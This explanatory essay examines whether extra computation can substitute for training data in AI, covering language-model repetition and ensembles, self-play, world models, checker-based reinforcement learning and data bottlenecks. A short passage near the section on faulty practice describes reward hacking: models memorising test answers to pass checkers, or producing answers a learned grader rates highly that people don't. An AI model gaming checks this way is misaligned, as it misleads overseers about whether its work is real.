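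The 5.17-fold saving is an extrapolation to an ensemble that combines all the improvements and has unlimited members of unlimited size. But the improvements carried over to other tests. The best ensemble beat the best model without the stronger regularisation by an average of 9% on three sets of questions. In further training on mathematical text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat the default method trained on all 73 billion, which the researchers count as a 17.5-fold saving in data.

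These methods take a great deal of computation. For 200 million tokens, the compute-optimal size is only about 10 million parameters, and training a model of that size on one pass through the text takes about 10^16 FLOPs. The model with 1.4 billion parameters was trained on eight passes, which takes about 1,100 times as many. Still, an H100 running at its peak rate could do that in under four hours. Faster chips make such methods more practical and allow larger ensembles. Doubling the number of members roughly halves the distance to the limit, so each further doubling takes twice as much additional computation as the last for about half the improvement.

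### More savings, and why they don't multiply

The AI lab Q Labs runs a benchmark called Slowrun, in which all participants train models on the same 100 million tokens of web text with almost unlimited computing power. In March 2026 the lab reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency, meaning that training on 100 million tokens achieved results that would normally require a billion.

Xu and colleagues used extra computing in another way, by training the model on each passage twice, once as written and once with random words hidden. The model predicts the next token both times, but the hidden words keep it from relying on recognising the exact passage. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 million tokens, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. At 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that the method helped as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text.

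The 8.5-fold saving from model size, the 5.17-fold saving from Kim and colleagues' recipe and the 10-fold saving from Slowrun should not be multiplied into a total of about 440. That would count the same improvement several times, because a larger model is already part of Kim and colleagues' recipe. The figures also have different starting points. The 8.5-fold figure comes from comparing an infinitely large model with a compute-optimal one that reads its text once, while Kim and colleagues' baseline already repeats its text and has unlimited parameters.

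Separate techniques can overlap if they fix the same fault. Earlier researchers had found that masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, learned better from scarce text than ordinary language models. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with the usual weight decay, getting a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. When they strengthened the weight decay in both, the diffusion model lost its advantage, with a loss of 3.48 against the ordinary model's 3.42. Much of the benefit of hiding tokens was protection against overfitting, which weight decay could also provide.

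Xu and colleagues measured their 1.3-fold saving on top of strong weight decay, so those two gains combine. Only a test could show whether the saving would also combine with an ensemble's gain.

### Why repetition is worth less at larger scale

Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so small experiments matter less if their savings fade as the data grows. Qin and colleagues measured this for repeated text by adding a term to the scaling law:

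L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η × D′)^β

D′ is the number of extra tokens a developer makes by repeating or rewriting the original text. The factor η is the value of each extra token relative to a fresh one, where 1 means equal value and 0 means no value.

They found that η falls as the amount of extra text increases, so the total benefit approaches a ceiling. In their fit, the ceiling for a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens is about four times the original text. By the same fit, three extra epochs are worth 2.1 times the original text, and the next twelve add only another 1.8 times.

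The ceiling falls as models and their training text grow. The figures below follow from the fitted constants for models that start with 20 fresh tokens per parameter. The last two rows go beyond the experiments, which stopped at 600 million parameters and 30 billion fresh tokens.

| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Most that the text can be worth with unlimited repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 280 million | 20 times as much fresh text |
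| 600 million | 12 billion | 5 times |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.5 times |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6 times |

In this fit, nearly all of the decline comes from the growing amount of text. If the fit held up to the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's model, endless repetition would help only as much as adding about 15% more text. The exact figure is unreliable, because 33 trillion tokens is a thousand times the size of the largest corpus that Qin and colleagues tested.

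A common rule of thumb, based on an earlier study, is that repeating text for up to four epochs is almost as good as using fresh text. But Qin and colleagues estimate that four epochs is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on a compute-optimal amount of text, and that larger models or those trained on more text should repeat it less.

Kim and colleagues were more optimistic, predicting that their data saving would persist with larger amounts of text. The papers may not conflict, since Qin and colleagues didn't test ensembles, which might keep extracting new information from the same text after repetition has stopped helping. But Kim's prediction comes from extending a curve, and nobody has tested it with trillions of tokens. For now, the evidence suggests that extra computing replaces data best when data is scarce.

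### Writing new text from old

A developer can also use computing power to rewrite the text. Qin and colleagues had a small language model turn each document into as many as 16 new versions, such as a table or a list of questions and answers. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, training on these versions was clearly better than repeating the original text for models below about 50 million parameters, and clearly worse for models above 190 million. They expect rewriting to be useless for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

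Rewriting isn't a pure exchange of computing for data, because the model that did it had been trained on a great deal of other text, and some information from that text could have ended up in the new versions. Qin and colleagues also leave the computing used for rewriting out of their FLOP counts.

*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025) describes a method that creates new training data from the corpus itself, without outside help. A model first learns how the documents in the corpus relate to one another, then uses this to write new documents related to the old ones. Ordinary pretraining mostly teaches a model how words relate within one document, so it makes little use of connections between documents, such as a news report about a flood and an article about river engineering. In tests with a model of 3 billion parameters, training on the new documents worked better than repeating the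 old ones for the same amount of computing.

The new documents help by making connections easier to learn. They can't contain facts about the world that were missing from the corpus, except by a lucky guess.

### Practising on artificial patterns

Some researchers have tried to give models useful habits before training them on language, by first training them on patterns that a computer can generate without limit. This is called pre-pretraining. Some of the patterns are nested brackets of many types, each of which has to close. The model must keep track of which brackets are still open, much as a reader must remember the subject of a long sentence. Other patterns come from neural cellular automata, grids of symbols in which a small random network repeatedly updates each cell according to its neighbours. To predict the next grid, the model has to infer the hidden update rule.

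If this worked, it would be a very easy way to substitute computing for data, because the patterns take only computing to make. Early results were promising. One team reported that training on 164 million tokens of automata lowered the perplexity of a model with 1.6 billion parameters by 5.7%. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this means the loss fell by about 0.06.) Another team reported that brackets lowered perplexity by about 2%.

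Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* that much of the benefit depended on a weak comparison. They repeated the automata experiment and got a similar improvement of 5.4%. When they changed the random numbers that the model starts from, both versions improved, but the one without pre-pretraining improved more, and the gap closed.

They then asked whether to use part of a fixed computing budget for pre-pretraining. With only 100 million tokens of real text and 10^18 FLOPs, training repeatedly on the text gave a lower loss than pre-pretraining on any of the artificial patterns. Pre-pretraining also did no better when text was plentiful or in a run with 50 billion tokens.

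The computing did help when it was added to the normal training. With 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, both brackets and automata lowered the loss, even compared with the best starting values. By a billion tokens, the advantage had disappeared. This resembles Qin and colleagues' result for repetition, although the method is quite different.

Part of the reason may be that the models lost their skill with the patterns once they began training on language. Mixing in the patterns throughout training preserved the skill but didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of real text. Stern and colleagues still think artificial data could be useful in some other form.

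### What do the 2026 loss records show?

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that the models hadn't trained on. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by loss and use it in shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

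Most of that fall was recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. The ratio depends on how one draws the trend lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

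A faster fall in loss isn't necessarily a gain in data efficiency. OpenAI could have changed any of several quantities in the scaling law by building larger models, using more text, or finding a training recipe that lets models learn more from the same text. It could also have added more code to the training text, which would make the test easier. Only a better recipe would make the models more data-efficient.

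The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. OpenAI could then have used the computing power that had built up in the meantime to do several larger training runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim this is certain, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

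The models' losses fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. The larger GPT-4.5 did better, and steady improvement began with GPT-5.3. After such a long flat stretch, any progress looks like a sharp acceleration.

The measurement may have flaws too. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the newer tokens contain more text, each is harder to predict, which could hide some progress. But the change came long before 2026, so it can't explain the recent fall. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

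In December 2026, Anthropic published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in reply to Pachocki. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. We would expect this pattern if delayed scaling caused much of OpenAI's break. The companies used different test texts, so their loss values are not comparable.

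Loss also leaves out what models learn after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that two such indices show no break in early 2026. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, which loss doesn't measure. A gain in sample efficiency during reinforcement learning wouldn't show up in either company's curve.

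Both companies plotted loss against time. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOPs instead of dates. That would show whether the newer models simply used more computing, but it wouldn't isolate data efficiency, because the same number of FLOPs can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot.

Patel and Han's experiments illustrate the difference. They combined training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, and tested the resulting small models on questions. Better recipes cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, and better text cut it by 12. Improved text can therefore make a model look like a better learner when its way of learning hasn't changed. (They warn that the choice of text may matter less for large models.)

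A clearer test would be to train models on the same text using OpenAI's 2023 and 2026 recipes, then count how many tokens each needs to reach a given loss. Kim and colleagues made this kind of comparison with 200 million tokens, but neither company's record includes one for a leading model.

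## When can a fast computer make its own experience?

A fast computer can make its own experience when it has the rules of an environment, or a good enough approximation of them. It can then practise in simulation, and a faster machine gets more practice in a day. Chess programs have done this with exact rules, while other programs learn approximate rules from recordings or from a few hours of play. The learner may still need millions of games, but it can play them quickly. The practice is useful only if success in the simulation carries over to the real environment.

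### Practising with exact rules

AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules alone. It played both sides of every game, beginning with random moves. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations. Its network then learned to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. The improved network guided the next searches, so the games it learned from kept getting better.

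According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), AlphaZero needed about 20 million games, played in 4 hours, to surpass people at chess, and about 44 million, played in 9 hours, to beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time. That is nearly 1,400 games a second. At ten games a day, a person would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million.

All this practice reduced how much AlphaZero had to search during a match. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, nearly 900 times as many, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero could still win because its training had taught it which positions were worth examining.

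Self-play from random moves doesn't work for every game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, a program that plays a strategy game in which players build armies and see only part of the map. Once a beginner has learned to use ground troops, random experimenting almost never produces the precise sequence of actions, over thousands of steps, needed to build aircraft and use them well.

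AlphaStar therefore began by imitating people. It trained on about 971,000 human games, or 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. In a smaller experiment, a version that used no human data was rated 149, below the game's own "very easy" computer opponent at 418. The version that made the fullest use of human data was rated 1,540.

Twelve programs then played in a league for 44 days, each training on 32 of Google's AI chips. Ordinary self-play can go in circles, with strategy A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Some of the league's programs therefore trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players. A rough estimate of the league's experience is

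12 programs × 25,000 steps per second × 0.369 seconds of play per step × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years of play

AlphaStar's league as a whole generated about 110,000 seconds of play every second by running many games at once. AlphaStar still needed an extremely large amount of data to learn, but generating it took only six weeks.

### Learning the rules from experience

Most environments don't come with rules that a computer can run, so a program has to learn a world model instead. The usual method of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) with a world model repeats four steps:

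1. The program plays the real game for a while and records what happens.
2. It trains the world model to predict what follows each action, including any reward.
3. It practises on sequences that the world model generates.
4. It returns to the real game with its improved play and records more.

Returning to the real game matters because a better player reaches situations that the earlier records don't cover. New records correct the world model's predictions in those situations.

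EfficientZero V2 uses its world model to look a few moves ahead, much as AlphaZero did with the real rules. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, gave it 400,000 frames of each of 26 Atari games. That is just under two hours of play per game, and a five-hundredth of what DQN had in 2015. They scored each game on a scale that sets random play at 0 and a person at 1:

score = (program's points − random points) ÷ (person's points − random points)

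The median score was 1.29 and the mean 2.43, but individual games varied enormously.

| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

People did better than EfficientZero V2 on 11 of the 26 games, and on 9 they beat all nine programs that Wang and colleagues compared. Lu, Xia and colleagues explain in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) that in Freeway, the player has to cross a busy road before getting any reward. If a program never gets across, its records contain no rewards, so its world model can't learn where rewards come from. Faster practice would only produce more imagined games without a reward. People have an advantage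 because they already know a good deal about roads and games.

### Practising without touching the game

Dreamer 4 learns without any live play. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. Its task was to find diamonds, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

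Dreamer 4 first learned a world model from the recordings. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. Finally, it practised inside the world model, starting each imagined sequence from a recorded moment. When Hafner and colleagues then tested it in the real game, over 1,000 games of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found diamonds in 0.7%. No earlier program had found diamonds without practising in the real game. VPT, an older program, learned from 270,000 hours of video but rarely got further than making sticks.

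Dreamer 4 was still not especially sample-efficient. Its recordings contain about 183 million frames, at 20 frames a second. Its predecessor, DreamerV3, learned from scratch to find diamonds within 100 million steps of its own play, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). The comparison is loose because Dreamer 4 had to use the mouse to work the game's crafting menus. Dreamer 4's main achievement was learning from existing recordings, which matters most where a half-trained program could do damage, such as when it controls a robot.

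Dreamer 4's imagined Minecraft also ran hardly faster than the real game, generating 21 frames a second on one H100 compared with the game's 20. To practise much faster than real time, Dreamer 4 had to run many imagined games in parallel, and Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 chips.

Recordings may become easier to obtain. Most video on the internet doesn't include the player's key presses, but Dreamer 4's world model needed them for only a small part of its data. Trained on all the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions, it got at least 85% of the benefit of having actions for every hour.

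### What has overtaken these programs?

EfficientZero V2 still held the record on the two-hour Atari test in mid-2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Programs without a world model have also improved. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) modified one such program, BBF, to average the estimates of five copies of its network. This raised the average over the middle half of its scores from 0.84 to 0.96, using about eight times the computing. Making a single network equally large took 14 times the computing and lowered the score to 0.72. As with language models trained on little text, extra computing saved data only when the researchers used it in the right way.

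Advances in Minecraft have been larger. *Embodied Graph* (2026) describes a program whose world model represents the relations between things in the game. The program was the only one of those compared, including DreamerV3, to find diamonds within 5 million steps of real play, a twentieth of the steps DreamerV3 was originally given.

In October 2026, four AI agents went much further than diamonds and finished the game by killing its final dragon. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, report that the agents took 27 hours and 14 minutes and died 605 times. They didn't practise in a world model. They already knew a lot about Minecraft from their training text, and they played by writing short programs that could detect blocks behind solid rock. Each agent had a program running about 40% of the time and spent the rest reading results, thinking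 and writing. If the reading, thinking and writing had been instant, the programs would still have taken about 11 hours, because the game ran in real time.

A learner that can read a task's rules may need very little practice of any kind. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of simulated tasks and asked it to write programs to perform them. Astra tested each program in the simulator and revised it. The finished programs ran without Astra's help.

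In a small maze with a locked door, Astra needed 1,789 steps of play to reach the target success rate, while DreamerV3 needed 400,000. On six tasks that involved following written instructions, Astra succeeded every time with no practice and no recorded examples. Reading the code helped much less with delicate movement. Astra needed about 530,000 steps on a simulated two-legged walker, only a sixth fewer than a standard program without a world model. On recorded walking and running tasks, its programs scored below most of the standard methods.

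The comparison with DreamerV3 is uneven because DreamerV3 had to discover rules that Astra could read, and Astra had already been through an enormous amount of training. Even so, the experiment shows how far computation can replace trial and error when a capable system has the complete rules. AlphaZero also had the complete rules, but it had to play millions of games to find out what followed from them.

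### Does imagined experience count?

Byrnes thinks that comparisons with people should count AlphaZero's self-play, and the number of games supports him. To play 44 million games, a person would have to finish one every ten seconds of waking life for 20 years, so people can't be practicing on that scale in their heads.

The usual reply is that only real samples are scarce, because they take time and money to collect and a robot can break in the process. Imagined samples, like reread text, add no new information about the environment. On this view, AlphaZero's 44 million games count as computation, like its FLOPs, and measure how much work it took to discover what the rules of chess imply.

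Byrnes agrees that replay and imagined practice are useful and important for an engineer with plenty of computing power and strictly limited data. But he considers them largely irrelevant to the question of whether AI learns as the brain does. The reply doesn't answer that question, because a program that needs two hours of play and an enormous amount of imagined practice may be working quite differently from a person who needs only the two hours of play.

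Counting imagined steps wouldn't measure learning ability well either. On a set of simulated movement tasks, EfficientZero V2 imagined 32 situations for each decision, which would come to 3.2 million over 100,000 decisions. A rival program, TD-MPC2, imagined 9,216 per decision, nearly 300 times as many, and scored about the same with the same amount of real experience. The extra imagined steps mainly added computation.

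### Mathematics and code

In mathematics and programming, as in chess, a computer can often check the result. A test can show whether a program gives the right output, and a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes reinforcement learning on such tasks as a way of making data. The developer uses computing power to generate many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model learns to produce more like them.

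A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 20 of 100 attempts are right. The average is 0.2, so each right attempt is 0.8 above it and each wrong one 0.2 below. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. (The full method also adjusts for how widely the scores vary.)

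If all 100 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. As Patel points out, the model must therefore have some chance of finding the solution before this training begins. If that chance is one in 1,000 per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts will include at least one success 63% of the time. If it is one in a million, they will include one only 0.1% of the time, and a machine that made ten times as many attempts in the same period would raise that to 1%. AlphaZero avoided this problem because its opponent was always as weak as it was. Language models are more like AlphaStar, and need examples from people before they can learn from practice.

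A checker can also help a computer search for the answer to a single hard problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. One agent working continuously would need about a century to do 880,000 hours of work.

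The agents needed no new measurements of real fluids because the question was about what the equations imply. But they started with a model that had learned from a great deal of human mathematics, and they may have had more specific help. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

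Developers have little reason to train a world model for tasks like these. Running a program's tests usually takes less computation than predicting their results with a large network, and is more accurate. A world model would be more useful where each test is slow.

### When practice teaches the wrong lesson

A learner that practises in a faulty simulator can do well there but badly at the real task. Lu and colleagues tested this with Pong, a simple table tennis game scored from −21 to 21. They trained five programs in the normal way, alternating between the real game and the world model. They then froze each world model and trained a new player entirely inside it.

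| Program | Score after normal training | Score of a new player trained only in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In the imagined games of Pong, the ball sometimes vanished or changed direction for no reason. The ball matters most in the game but takes up very little of the screen, so a world model can predict almost the whole picture correctly and still lose the ball. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 26 Atari games with four of the programs, and the new players did worse in at least 22 games for each program.

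During normal training, a world model has to be accurate only for the kinds of situation that the current player reaches, and fresh experience keeps correcting it. A new player moves differently at first, so it enters situations that the model predicts poorly. This seems to be part of the explanation. When Lu and colleagues froze the world models partway through normal training, two of the five programs clearly got worse, but one didn't get worse at all.

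Training the world models to focus more on the ball improved the results for four of the five by 6 to 12 points, though all remained far from a perfect score. A person also had to identify the ball as important, which is easy in Pong but much harder when success depends on something that doesn't occupy a fixed patch of the screen.

Dreamer 4 learned inside a frozen world model, probably because it stayed close to the data the model was trained on. It had already learned to imitate people, its training penalised it for departing far from their behaviour, and every imagined sequence began with a real moment. These precautions also make it harder to discover a strategy that no person in the recordings had tried.

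Errors also build up over long sequences, because each prediction starts from the one before. If a world model had a 99% chance of getting each step right, 86% of its 15-step sequences would be free of errors, but only 37% of its 100-step sequences. Wang and colleagues suggest that even DreamerV3's 15 steps may be too many. EfficientZero V2 relies on rewards from real play early in training, when its world model is least accurate. The error of the world model in *Embodied Graph* stayed nearly constant over long sequences, while DreamerV3's grew. Dreamer 4's world model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

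An automatic checker can have gaps too. If it tests a program on ten inputs, a program that only stores the ten right answers will pass. A faster machine will find such shortcuts sooner, and training will reinforce them, because the checker can't distinguish them from real solutions.

Many tasks have no quick check. Testing a new way of training models means training a model, and testing a drug means waiting to see how patients respond. Other tasks, such as giving good advice, have no direct test that a computer can run. Developers can train a second model to check answers by predicting how people would rate them. But this checker only approximates human judgement, so a model that practises against it for long enough may find answers that the checker rates highly and people don't.

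## Does needing more data hold a fast learner back?

Needing more data holds a fast learner back when the data arrive slowly and extra copies of the learner can't collect them sooner. A thousand robots that share their practice can make up for learning a thousand times less efficiently than a person. But extra copies can't make a patient respond to a drug sooner or add to the record of past disasters. When data are only expensive, collecting more is worthwhile if enough people will use the finished skill to cover the cost.

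### Robots, patients and disasters

The table applies the calendar-time relation to three hypothetical tasks, leaving out computing time. In the first row, each copy of the learner has its own robot.

| Task | One copy | 1,000 copies | A million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a robot skill that takes 10,000 hours of practice | 417 days | 10 hours | 100 minutes |
| Find out whether a drug works when the outcome takes a year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
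| Measure, to within 10%, the rate of a disaster that happens five times a century | 7,700 years | 7,700 years | 7,700 years |

Suppose a person needs 10 hours to master the robot skill and a program needs 10,000. One robot practising day and night would take 417 days. A thousand robots practising at the same time could send their recordings to a central program, which trains on all of them and sends back improved parameters. They would finish in 10 hours, as quickly as the person, although the program still needs a thousand times as much data.

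Pooling stops helping at some point, because the robots have to try out each improvement before the program can learn what to fix next. If an attempt lasts a minute and the program has to improve 100 times in a row, practice takes at least 100 minutes. With these numbers, adding robots beyond the first 6,000 would save no time. The attempts also have to vary, since the program learns little more from a thousand nearly identical attempts than from one.

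Copying helps again once the program has learned, because the copies don't need to practise. A thousand people would each need 10 hours of practice, or 10,000 hours in total, which is as much as the program needed. If a million robots use the skill, the program's practice works out at 36 seconds per robot. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay by Byrnes, lists merging what different copies have learned among the advantages a brain-like machine would have over people.

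Robotics shows that pooled data may not be enough. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that a person can learn within hours to operate almost any robot arm or humanoid remotely. Yet robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work. The operator uses the robot's cameras and motors, so poor hardware can't explain why a program fails at a task that the operator can do. Patel doesn't give a source for the millions of hours, and demonstrations differ from a robot's own practice. But open-ended work will keep producing situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

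### Waiting for a drug to work

A trial's organisers can treat all their patients at the same time, so following 3,000 people for a year takes no longer than following 30. But they can't replace a year of following one patient with a month of following each of twelve. A million copies of a program would still have to wait a year for the results, even if they might analyse them in seconds.

Better thinking could still save time by finding more effective drugs. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and small benefits take large studies to detect. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 3,100 patients to show that a drug raises the recovery rate to 55%, but only about 35 to show that it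 raises the rate to 90%, and they can recruit 35 much sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough.

A program that chose drugs well would also need fewer trials in a row. If each drug has a one-in-ten chance of working and researchers test them one after another in year-long trials, they will wait ten years on average for a success. If the chance is one in two, they will wait two years. They could also test ten of the less promising drugs at once, which gives a 65% chance of at least one success in the first year.

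A year-long wait for an outcome gets shorter only if an earlier measurement reliably predicts that outcome. Amodei guesses that such measurements, called biomarkers, are the most important thing missing from research on ageing, where the outcome takes decades. He points out that researchers could double the human lifespan within ten years and not yet know it.

### Learning from five disasters

If a type of accident happened five times in the past century, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 a century. Running more copies of a program wouldn't narrow that range, because they would all read the same five reports. To measure the rate to within 10%, they would need nearly 400 accidents, which would take about 7,700 years at five a century.

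A clever learner could use indirect evidence instead. If an accident happens only when three safety systems fail together, engineers can test each system separately. If each fails once in 100 tests, and the failures are independent, the chance of all three failing together is one in a million. But a flood might disable all three at once, and five accidents are too few to show how often that happens.

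Amodei describes a similar shortage in particle physics. Physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them, and he isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He also mentions chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only ten days.

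The magazine Prospect reports that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events, such as political revolutions. But people have the same few past cases to learn from, so an AI system could match the best human forecasters and still make very uncertain predictions about when the next revolution will come.

### One training run, many users

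Poor sample efficiency matters much less if a great many people use the same skill. Patel imagines a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who could work on only one project at a time. But a company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions:

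cost per use = (cost of data and training ÷ number of uses) + cost of running the model once

Suppose the data and training for one skill cost $10 million. Spread over a billion uses, that adds one cent to each use. If a single firm uses the skill only 10,000 times, it adds $1,000 to each use. If the model saves $20 per use compared with paying a person, the savings cover the $10 million after 500,000 uses.

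The LessWrong essay on sample efficiency argues that AI could automate jobs rapidly even if it always needed 100 times as much data as people. Once a model is trained, each extra copy costs only the computing to run it. On this view, people would keep an advantage only in work that changes faster than models can learn it and that would cost more to automate than automation would save in wages.

In-context learning also lets models learn some new tasks from little data. According to the essay, a leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, and can pick up a project's coding conventions within a session. It has to reread the same documents in the next session, but that takes only computation.

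How far this goes depends on how much of a job is routine. Patel thinks companies can train models on the common tasks of analysts and accountants, but that people in many jobs face problems every day that are unlike anything in the training data. He counts software engineering among these jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026.

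### What does a new skill cost?

AI companies buy a lot of expert work to teach their models new skills. Patel points to job listings at the data suppliers Mercor and Surge for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who draft realistic securities filings and consultants who write sample market research. He says the industry earns billions of dollars a year.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives other examples. OpenAI's "Project Mercury" has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Scale AI, another supplier, has moved from ordinary crowd workers to credentialed experts. The company Mechanize builds practice environments out of real software.

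*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites Mechanize's description of its own work, in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to correct a single observed weakness. At that rate, 10,000 environments would take one engineer about 200 years. A thousand engineers could build them in ten weeks, so this kind of data is expensive but can be produced quickly.

Reed argues that the data for most tasks can't be bought because nobody has recorded people doing those tasks. The internet contains plenty of advice about raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing it. Without any relevant samples, even a more sample-efficient learner has nothing to learn from. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard gives the example of psychotherapy, where privacy prevents most recording,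 so even professors struggle to find real sessions to show their students.

But a new employee also arrives without a record of how the firm works. Forethought proposes that a sample-efficient program could learn a job by shadowing the person who does it. For more common jobs, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would supply about 300 years of experience.

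Reed doubts that AI researchers shut away in a data centre could develop such a learner, because they would have no varied real problems to test it on. He notes that the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written fixes that automatic graders accept. Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. For example, AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, and researchers developed the transformer for text before using it for images and robot control. These examples show that an algorithm can work in a new area, but they don't show that sample efficiency transfers too, because AlphaZero still needed millions of games.

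Even when the data exist, the companies that own them may not share them, because doing so could help train their competitors' AI. Forethought suggests that AI developers could pay with their own shares, or promise to use the resulting model only for the company that supplied the data. But if 1,000 firms each insisted on the second arrangement, each model would learn from one firm's data instead of the pooled data of all 1,000.

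### Three forecasts from the same gap

People who agree that AI learns inefficiently can disagree about what will happen next. Byrnes expects somebody to discover a very different and far more efficient algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that a single gaming GPU could run an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person, and could also train it from scratch. He expects training to adult level to take a couple of weeks.

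Byrnes told the LessWrong essay's author that sample efficiency isn't his main reason. He relies more on estimates of how much the brain computes and stores. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which is less than the memory of the computer in a Tesla.

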